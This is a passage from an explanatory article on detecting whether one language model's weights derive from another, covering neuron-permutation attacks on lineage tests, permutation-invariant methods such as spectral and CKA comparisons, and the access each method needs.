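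The basic test relies on neurons staying in place, so permuting them defeats it. Each neuron in a Llama MLP has two lists of weights, and anyone who moves the neuron has to move both together. The more robust version of the test therefore matches the two models' neurons twice, once by the responses from each list, and checks whether the two assignments agree. They agree for related models even if the neurons have been shuffled, but not for independent models.

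This version separated all the related pairs from the 141 independent ones, although its result behaves like a p-value only in practice, without a mathematical guarantee. In a harsher attack, Zhu and colleagues replaced the MLPs in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, one at a time with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the old outputs. The test still detected the relationship in every case.

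These results are encouraging for identification, but they don't measure Ψ. Matching only 5 percent of a layer's 14,336 neurons correctly and the rest at random would already give a p-value of around 10⁻⁹. The study comes closest to identifying individual neurons when it compares Llama 3.1-8B with Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta made by pruning the larger model. The matching suggests that the 8,192 neurons in the smaller model's first MLP came from throughout the original 14,336. Without a list from Meta of which neurons it kept, nobody can check the individual matches.

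#### Avoiding the order altogether

Several methods from 2026 trace a model's origin without matching neurons, by comparing quantities that stay the same when the neurons are reordered. In the three-neuron network from the beginning, output D weights A, B and C by 3, 1 and 2. Multiplying each neuron's weight vector by its weight in D and adding the results gives 3(1, −1) + 1(1, 2) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 1). Swapping A and B changes the order of the terms but not the total.

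*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) computes its score from products of weight matrices. In a test on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, shuffling the MLP neurons removed more than 93 percent of the signal from a direct cosine comparison but changed this score by less than 10⁻⁷. However, Zhu and colleagues describe changes that preserve a model's output and evade HuRef, an earlier test also based on products of weights.

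*Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses spectral fingerprints of the weights. A matrix's spectrum is usually summarised by its singular values, which don't change when the matrix's rows are reordered.

Models' responses can also be compared without regard to the order of their features. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which records how similarly a model responds to each pair of inputs and compares these similarities between models. Each similarity is a sum over all the recorded features, so their order doesn't affect the result. Multiplying all the features by the same number doesn't affect it either, but rescaling them separately does. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also ignores feature order when it describes how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer.

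A tool that reads weights by position is not protected against reordering of the neurons. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares models using samples of 100 to 300 MB, which avoids downloading the full 15 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model. It chooses sampling positions based on the identity of each weight matrix, so reordering the neurons would put different weights in those positions. The effect on its verdict depends on which of its four kinds of evidence survive the reordering.

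### The access each method needs

| Method | What the owner keeps | Access to the suspect network | Recovers the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ranking | one number per neuron | weights | only if the norms barely change |
| Cosine matching | the original weights | weights | yes |
| Layer-input probes | one probe per neuron | feeding a layer directly and reading its responses | yes |
| Response matching | the inputs and the original responses | running the network and reading internal responses | yes |
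| Matrix products or spectra | the original weights or a summary of them | weights | no |
| CKA | the inputs and a summary of the original responses | running the network and reading internal responses | no |
| Output comparison | the original outputs | running the network | no |

*TokenPrint* (2026) is an example of the last kind. It needs 250 forward passes per model and works even for models that share no weights. An owner with only this level of access can gather evidence that a model is a copy, but can't restore its neurons to their original order, because permuting them doesn't change the outputs.
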